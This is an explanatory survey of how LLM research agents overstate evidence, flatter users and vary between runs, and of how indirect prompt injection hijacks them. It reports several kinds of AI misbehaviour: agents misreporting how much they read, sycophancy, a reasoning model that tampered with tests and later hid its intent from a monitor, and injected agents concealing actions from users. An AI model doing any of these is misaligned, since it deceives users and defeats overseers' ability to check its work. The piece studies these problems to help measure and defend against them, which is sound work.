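Even if every citation supports its sentence, an agent's conclusion can claim more than its sources justify. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term smoothing for writing an unqualified conclusion from sources that are mixed or conditional. One agent reported that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem caused by uneven data. The sources it cited showed that the technique helps, but that performance still gets worse as the data become more uneven.

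To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues first extract the main conclusions from a report. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. They sort the evidence by topic so that a judge can compare both kinds on the same topic. The judge scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing. The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, one of their four sets of questions.

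| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two people disagreed with each other fairly often, though usually by one point. The gap between Gemini and the rest is too wide for these disagreements to explain.

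GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol do best here, but in OverclaimBench both misled users about how much they had read in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews. Apparently a model can be careful about what its sources show and still misreport its coverage of them, so neither score can replace the other.

One cause is that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited on these questions, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search-result extracts, which were typically under 600 characters, and a research paper's qualifications rarely appear in its first 600 characters.

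Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell only from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Telling the models to match each claim to the evidence, without giving them the documents, lowered the shares to 26% and 44%. Doing both lowered them to 12% and 25%. The models can evidently write more careful conclusions than they normally do, so it is reasonable to ask what training taught them to do by default.

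### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The wording of a question can lead an agent to overstate. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when someone asked which of two approaches looked more promising. The question presupposes a winner, and the agents tended to name one and drop the qualifications that made the choice uncertain.

A sycophantic agent goes further and adopts the user's assumption even though it is wrong. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested for this by altering competition problems so that the statement to prove was false. GPT-5, the best model in the study, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the rate is probably out of date. The test still shows that a request for a proof can elicit sycophancy, even without a flattering tone or a discussion of opinions.

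A user who objects to an agent's answer may be right, so changing the answer is sycophantic only if the agent does so because the user disagreed, rather than because of the user's argument.

### How a reward comes apart from its purpose

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can't measure the quality of the work directly at this scale, so the grader measures a proxy, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a rater prefers the answer. Better work usually scores higher, but so does anything that fools the grader, and training reinforces both because it uses only the score. Researchers call fooling the grader in this way reward hacking.

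Suppose a model attempts a programming task ten times. Three attempts solve it, one interferes with the tests so that they appear to pass, and six fail. The grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the average score is 0.4. A common training method reinforces each attempt according to how far its score exceeds the average. All four passing attempts exceed it by 0.6, so the one that interfered with the tests is reinforced as strongly as each correct solution. On a harder task that the model cannot solve, only attempts that interfere with the tests are reinforced.

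*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model ended the program before the tests ran, or had the tests skipped, and the grader recorded a pass. It came to do this across many tasks, and it often wrote openly in its reasoning that it was about to cheat.

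In Advani's study of false success, judges rated failed runs that ended confidently above failed runs that admitted failure. A developer who trained a model with such a judge as the grader would reward it for reporting confidently even when it had failed.

Rewards for citations can be exploited in a similar way. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, includes a judge that accepts a cited passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. Another judge gives no credit to a factual claim that needs a citation and lacks one. An agent scored only on these tests would do well by attaching a roughly relevant page to every sentence. The models in *Cited but Not Verified* behaved much like this, nearly always citing pages on the right topic. It isn't possible to check whether such rewards caused their errors, because the companies don't publish their graders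 in enough detail.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests reward false answers even when nobody fools the grader. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should always guess rather than leave a blank.

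Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer score −*c*, and "I don't know" score 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With no penalty, *c* is 0 and answering raises the model's expected score however unsure it is. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

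OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

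In this account, grading explains why false answers survive, but they begin earlier. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. This is because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance instead, but the usual tests discourage that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since published the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

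The algebra is correct, but how much it explains is open to dispute. A penalty for wrong answers deters a model from guessing only when the model rates its chance of being right as low. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which makes the same argument about grading, adds that models systematically overestimate this chance. A model that puts its chance of being right at 90% but is right 60% of the time will still answer when the penalty is 3, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average. It would have to learn to estimate its own knowledge better before the penalty could deter these guesses.

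Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection in The Conversation in September 2025, arguing that people used to confident answers would abandon an assistant that often told them it didn't know. OpenAI is right that a model can avoid hallucinations by declining to answer, but a model that always declines is useless. Choosing *c* means deciding how many missing answers are as bad as one false one. That number should be high for a medical question but hardly matters for a list of gift ideas.

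The argument's main weakness for research agents is that it concerns single questions. A long report contains hundreds of claims, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover the ways a writer can hedge. An agent that makes mixed evidence look consistent has the relevant evidence, or could get it by opening the page, but leaves out the part that complicates the conclusion. Rewarding "I don't know" would do little about that, because the agent isn't guessing.

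One observation in the news study fits the theory. The assistants refused to answer 0.5% of the 3,113 questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Developers may have had other reasons to reduce refusals.

### Ratings that favour agreement

Many qualities that people want in an answer have no automatic test, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the reward model's scores for the two answers.

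Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers, one of which agrees with the user's opinion, and choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the agreeable answer about 0.4 points higher, since the natural logarithm of 60/40 is 0.41. The language model gets this extra reward whenever it agrees, whether or not the user is right. If nothing else in the reward offsets this, the model learns to agree nearly every time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

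Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed a large set of human comparisons of answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

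The tests before release didn't stop it. A trial with a small group of users had gone well, as expected, because it measured whether users liked the model and the new reward had trained the model to be liked. A check catches a faulty reward only if it measures something different from the reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the measured results were good.

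### Rewards that are harder to game

The most direct way to fix the incentive to guess is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models give a confidence *q* with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and *q*. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states a confidence of 60%, and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. This reward made the models' confidence more accurate without reducing how often they answered correctly, whereas training with right-or-wrong rewards alone made their confidence less accurate.

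This works when the grader has the right answer. For cited reports, developers need graders that are harder to fool. Based on the results in *Cited but Not Verified*, a grader that checks whether the cited page is on topic would pass 93.7% of GPT-5.4's citations, while one that checks the facts would pass 47.7%. The first grader would leave the model with hardly anything to learn. The paired search that Singha Roy and colleagues use, with one agent looking for support and the other for objections, would be stricter still, but scoring one attempt would take a lot of computation because both agents have to go over every cited document for each conclusion.

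Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate statement of whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the statement only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The method reveals misbehaviour but does not prevent it, and it helps the buyer only if the product shows the confession or acts on it.

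Keeping the two rewards separate also addresses the main worry about training for honesty. If a grader penalises the dishonesty it detects, training reinforces both honesty and dishonesty that the grader misses.

Baker and colleagues saw the second outcome. They had another model monitor the programming model's reasoning, and it caught 95% of the two main kinds of test-tampering, compared with 60% when it could see only the model's actions. They then made this monitor part of the reward, penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. This made the monitor much less useful, and the programs were no better. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train strongly against what a model writes in its reasoning, even though this means giving up some of the improvement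 such training brings at first.

The same could happen with citations. An agent penalized for dead links may stop inventing sources, or it may learn to cite real pages that don't support its claims, which is harder for readers to notice. None of these training experiments used long reports with citations, so it is not known which a research agent would learn.

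## Different answers to the same request

The buyer's agent may recommend one power station on Monday and another on Tuesday, even though the reviews, the budget and the request have not changed. A single bad recommendation could come from an agent that always gets such requests wrong or from one that usually gets them right. Only repeated runs can show which it is, and therefore whether asking again would help.

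### Measuring consistency

Outcome consistency is how close an agent comes to always succeeding or always failing when it repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. In one of their examples, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice, which would give that task a score of 0.04.

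Over *k* attempts at a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as a measure of whether retrying can turn failure into success, and pass^k as a measure of whether success is reproducible.

Suppose two agents work on the same four tasks. Agent A always solves three of them and never solves the fourth. Agent B has a 75% chance of solving each task on any given attempt.

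| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pass@5 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.999 |
| Pass^5 | 0.75 | 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.25 |

A programmer with good tests might prefer B, which almost always produces at least one working program in five attempts, while an airline would prefer A, whose failures are predictable. But an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 on consistency.

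Scores from only a few runs overstate an agent's consistency, because runs can agree by luck. Over five runs, B would score 0.40 on average instead of 0.25, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, so the early preprint understated consistency.

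Agents can also reach the same outcome through different steps. Trajectory consistency compares those steps, either by how often each type of action occurs or by the order of the actions. If one run searches, opens a page, searches again and opens another page, while a second run does both searches before opening either page, the two have identical action counts but score only 0.5 on order. Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary. Rabanser and colleagues mention a data analysis agent that might use 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request.

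Robustness to paraphrase is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. Because this compares averages, it would not fall if rewording made the agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and calculation. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. They ran every task five times. In further runs, they reworded the requests with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, changed the format of the data, and made tool calls fail at random.

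Two runs of the same task ended differently between 8% and 28% of the time, depending on the agent (outcome consistency of 0.55 to 0.87). The agents chose similar types of action from run to run (0.77 to 0.90) but varied more in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78).

Rewording the request reduced agents' success by different amounts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the lowest-scoring agent lost about a quarter of its successes. The effect was larger on GAIA for several models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading an instruction does limited damage in tau-bench, where few actions are valid, but can lead to an entirely different web search in GAIA.

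The agents coped better with injected faults, scoring between 0.81 and 1.00, but this test was mild. In the published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls go wrong, and the software retries each one up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. Only about 2% of calls would give the agent an error to handle.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. They define reliability as an average of consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. They also find that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

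The corrected scores for outcome consistency alone look somewhat better. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, and the next ten between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent succeeded only 17% of the time but scored 0.80 because it failed so regularly.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from only two benchmarks, and each agent ran in only one harness. The small number of tau-bench tasks is a particular weakness. Milletarì and Kundu separate the noise between repeated runs from the differences between tasks, and more runs reduce only the noise. By their formula, if an agent has a success rate of 80% and a consistency of 0.85, testing it on 26 tasks gives an estimate of its success rate on similar tasks with a standard error of about seven percentage points. Running each task 500 times instead of five would barely reduce that error.

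### Whether agents know which answers to doubt

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it solved than about those it failed.

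An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

Calibration varied from 0.36 to 0.93 and has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination ranged only from 0.54 to 0.75, and on GAIA it has not improved noticeably. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80%, had a discrimination score of 0.54. A user would know that about one in five of its answers was wrong but have almost no idea which. Such an agent would also be bad at deciding when to hand a task to a person.

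### Whether better models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need a separate measure of consistency, but they consider this irrelevant to current agents. How much a separate measure can add depends on the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, and at 95% the minimum is 0.81. At 80% the minimum is only 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency.

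Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* that a stronger model made a large difference. They gave two agents recorded data from 90 failures in web services built from many small programs, and asked which component had caused each failure. One agent queried the data in the database language SQL, and the other, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote its own analysis programs. Both worked through the cases three times with GPT-6 Luna and three times with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

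With Luna, the agents solved 32–36% of cases in some of the three runs but not all. With Sol, this share fell to 7–8%. Average accuracy rose from about 69% to 84% for the SQL agent and 87% for Codex. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points, so most of the improvement came from Sol regularly solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes.

Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible instability, but this explains only part of the drop. Instability would be highest if every case were equally hard, with 64% of cases unstable at 69% accuracy and 36% at 86% accuracy. Luna's instability was about half of its maximum and Sol's about a fifth.

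One can compare these figures with those of Rabanser and colleagues by converting both into the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) provides a third set, from agents that analysed the same simulated financial data three times and gave a yes-or-no conclusion each time.

| Agents | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues: four most accurate agents | 8–12% |
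| Rabanser and colleagues: other eleven agents | 13–28% |
| Bi and colleagues: GPT-6 Luna | 21–24% |
| Bi and colleagues: GPT-6.1 Sol | about 5% |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*: Opus, Sol and Terra | 12%, 15% and 20% |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*: Qwen3-32B | 47% |

The small Qwen model disagreed with itself almost as often as if it had answered by coin flip. In all three studies, then, stronger models tend to be more consistent, and the results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Some of the conflict is real, though, since Princeton's tracker reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

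The tasks probably explain much of this. The agents diagnosing failures worked from fixed records and had to name one component from a list. GAIA's agents search the open web, where two runs can easily read different pages. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar contrast within their study, with moderate gains in reliability on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models find and organise research papers, also reports that scores varied very little when every run received the same papers and more when the agents did their own searching. Bi and colleagues also tested newer models, which could explain some of the difference. Running the same models on live and recorded versions of the same tasks would help separate these explanations.

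A more capable agent can be less consistent than a weaker one if the tasks are hard enough. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, the two leading agents varied more between repeated attempts than the two cheapest (a variance of 0.125 against 0.054). The leading agents solved about half of their tasks, and a pass-or-fail result is least predictable at that rate. An agent that gradually improves from never solving a task to always solving it will usually pass through this stage.

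*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divided each model's error into bias, the mistakes it makes consistently, and variance, the mistakes that change from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

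Variance can make up a larger share of an agent's error even as its runs disagree less often. On a pass-or-fail task with success rate *p*, the total error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of the error is *p*. When an agent improves from 50% to 90% on a task, that share rises from 50% to 90%, while the chance that two runs disagree falls from 50% to 18%.

Greater capability therefore seems to remove inconsistency on tasks that are easy for an agent, but not on tasks near the limit of its ability. If people give better agents harder work, they may see as much inconsistency as before.

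### Where two runs part

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined what happened during each run. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, giving 1,140 records. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model.

Across runs, the sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the arguments, such as search terms and dates, scored only 0.69. When two runs differed, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order, so different wording in two reports is not in itself a reason for a buyer to worry.

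Differences in the tools the agent called predicted whether it succeeded, but differences in the arguments did not. When the ten runs used very similar tool sequences, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% when they didn't. Part of this link comes from the scoring, which required the agent to call certain tools, so a run that skipped one failed and also made the sequences less similar.

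Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the similarity of arguments from 0.72 to 0.52. Yagubyan concludes that writing clearer requests improves consistency more than changing the model, but this compares two different measures of effect size. On a common scale, vagueness accounts for about 9% of the variation in arguments and the choice of model for about 8%. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, also all predate the generation that Bi and colleagues tested.

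### Why the same request gives different results

The first source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, it should always take the most likely one, which ought to make the output repeatable.

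In practice it doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. A model's calculation contains an enormous number of such sums. To save time, servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference is enough to swap their ranking, so the buyer's recommendation can depend slightly on how busy the service is.

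An agent magnifies small differences between runs. One changed word in a search query may return a different page, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that page. If each of twenty decisions has a 2% chance of going differently, about a third of repeat runs will differ in at least one decision.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that a temperature of zero never reduced the variation in overall scores between runs and sometimes increased it. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the runs in that study began to diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Users may also be unable to set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting when accessed through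 Amazon's cloud service, which also offered no way to repeat the same random draws.

An average score can stay almost the same while many individual results change. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent running at temperature zero solved 88 of 100 tasks the first time and 91 the second. Nine tasks went from failure to success and six from success to failure, so 15 results changed although the total rose by only three. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested programs that use a language model to scan add-ons for agents. Overall scores were generally stable over three runs, but two of the scanners changed their verdict on 57% and 64% of the add-ons in one collection. A scanner can therefore look dependable to a company that reads only the average, even though submitting the same add-on again might produce a different verdict.

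Long conversations can add to the variation. Bi and colleagues cite a study by Philippe Laban and others in which models did worse when users revealed a task over several turns, mainly because the results became less reliable. Bi and colleagues' own agents also took many steps, but with Luna they were about as unstable as a version that answered in a single call. This may be because the agents had the full task from the start.

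The material an agent reads also changes. Websites update their pages, search engines reorder their results, and companies alter the tools and databases that agents use. An outsider may also have changed a page deliberately. The buyer sees only that the recommendation has changed. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (2026) addresses this by comparing answers, findings and citations separately, which helps show whether two runs disagreed because they cited different sources or because they reasoned differently about the same ones.

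### Voting over several runs

An obvious remedy is to run the agent several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the agent is right 70% of the time. With five independent runs, the majority is right whenever at least three runs are:

10(0.7³ × 0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the agent is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.32. Voting makes the agent more consistent in both cases, but in the second case it does so by making the agent wrong more often.

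An average success rate doesn't show which case applies. Voting would raise Agent B's accuracy from 75% to about 90%, because B is right more often than not on every task. It wouldn't help Agent A, which makes the same errors each time. With more than two possible answers, voting can also help an agent that is right less than half the time. If the agent is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over many answers, the right answer will usually still get the most votes.

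These calculations assume that the runs fail independently, which is optimistic because the runs share a model and usually a search engine. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Suppose that for 20% of requests, all five runs find the same outdated review and get the answer wrong. On the other requests, each run is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. A single run is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority answer is right only 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding more runs could not raise that above 80%.

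Voting is also harder to apply to reports. Two reports almost never match word for word, so the software would have to extract something comparable to vote on, such as the recommended model or the stated capacity. Voting on each item separately might then produce a combination that no single run had argued for. Actions are harder still, since an agent can't issue a refund five times to compare the results, so the vote would have to happen before the agent acts. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one.

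Other remedies deal with particular causes. A developer can save the search results so that every run reads the same pages, although they will become outdated. A user can state the budget and the maximum weight instead of asking for "a good one". Extra reasoning seems less promising. Bi and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by only two to four points while taking 1.5 to 4 times as long. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made errors somewhat more consistent, but that errors were less consistent in runs where a model happened to reason for longer.

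When repeated runs of an agent disagree, showing the disagreement may be more useful than reporting only the majority answer. If three runs recommend one power station and two recommend another, the buyer learns that the choice is close or that the agent's recommendation is uncertain. The buyer learns less from five identical answers, because all five runs may have made the same mistake.

### When answers should differ

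Users sometimes want variation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would score well on consistency but be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. In research, one exceptional attempt can be more valuable than many steady ones. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had an agent try to improve scientific models and found that gains from routine engineering recurred from run to run, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. Because the paper aimed to find promising ideas, it judged the agent by its best run.

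The buyer's request lies between these cases. If two power stations suit the buyer equally well, the agent can harmlessly pick a different one each day, provided it says the choice is close. Pan and colleagues sensibly suggest that repeated runs should not contradict one another when the system claims certainty. An agent that calls one power station the clear winner on Monday and another on Tuesday has misled the buyer at least once, even if both are good products.

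Giving different answers to the same request can be unfair even when the answers are equally good. For example, an airline might reasonably either grant or refuse a certain kind of refund. But if its agent grants the refund to one customer and refuses it to another in the same circumstances, the second customer has a fair complaint. A reviewer who saw only one of the decisions would find nothing wrong with it.

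## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent may change its recommendation overnight because someone deliberately caused the change. Suppose a seller adds a line, invisible to people, to one of the buyer's twenty review pages, instructing any AI system that reads the page to recommend the seller's power station. This is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent follows the instruction.

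### One stream of text

The model's context is a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where the developer's instructions, the buyer's request and each tool result begin, but the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to. Nothing in the computation stops a sentence on the seller's page from affecting the model the way a sentence from the buyer would.

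Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted visitors' input into database commands, so an attacker could type a command where the site expected a name. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and it is hard to see how they could, because interpreting text is what makes them useful. For example, an agent asked to set up a device from its manual has to follow the instructions in it.

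In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the only kind that matters to the buyer, the injected text comes from something the agent reads, and the user is usually the victim. Web pages, emails and files are the obvious routes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds images, audio and messages from other agents.

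Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues brought indirect injection to wide attention in 2023 with *Not What You've Signed Up For*, which demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2024, the benchmark AgentDojo provided simulated email, banking and travel tasks for testing attacks and defences. On InjecAgent, another benchmark from that period, GPT-4 followed the injected instructions between 24% and 47% of the time.

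### Changed answers and changed actions

The consequences of an injection depend on what the system can do. Qi and colleagues point out that an injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run code or leak data. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to expose a company's sensitive data without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

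Most experiments measure whether hidden instructions change the agent's actions, because a program can easily check whether the agent made a forbidden tool call. Changes to the agent's answers are harder to score. They are also harder for the user to notice, because a planted recommendation looks like the agent's own judgement, while an unauthorised payment appears on a bank statement.

An attack can also change both what the agent does and what it tells the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public contest in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

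### Injections on real web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web addresses, about half of an October 2025 crawl, for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases. They then excluded matches in tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches with two other services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

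Most of the injections had nothing to do with selling. The largest group (8,894) was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Others told AI systems not to reuse the page's content (4,093) or were meant to expose automated visitors (3,096). Only 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations. Of these, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 542 demanded a citation (from only two hosts) and 502 demanded a positive review (from 85 hosts). The counts overlap because an injection could have several aims.

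A buyer would be unlikely to notice these injections, because about 87% were invisible to human visitors. They were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, or the page's styling hid them. Injections also tend to stay in place. Of the pages for which Khodayari and colleagues could find a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML code, which preserves signs that a passage is hidden. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it.

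These figures probably understate what a determined seller could achieve. The search could find only phrases that researchers already knew, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while showing a clean page to crawlers. Nearly all the injections it found were blunt commands to abandon the current task, which models have had the most chances to learn to ignore. The average of eight pages per million is also a poor guide to a buyer's risk, because shopping was among the topics with higher rates, even on popular sites. However, the test counted a model as compromised if it obeyed any injected instruction, so 1.6% is not the rate at which recommendations changed.

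### Success rates in contests and system cards

The contest offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could make agents take harmful actions, in most scenarios without the agent revealing this in its final message. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

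Those models are now old. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports much lower rates on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from the same series of contests. It also reports a harder test, for which Gray Swan, the contests' organiser, trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. The attacker then had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against the newer models.

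| Model, with reasoning | Known attacks: success in one try | Known attacks: success within 15 tries | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
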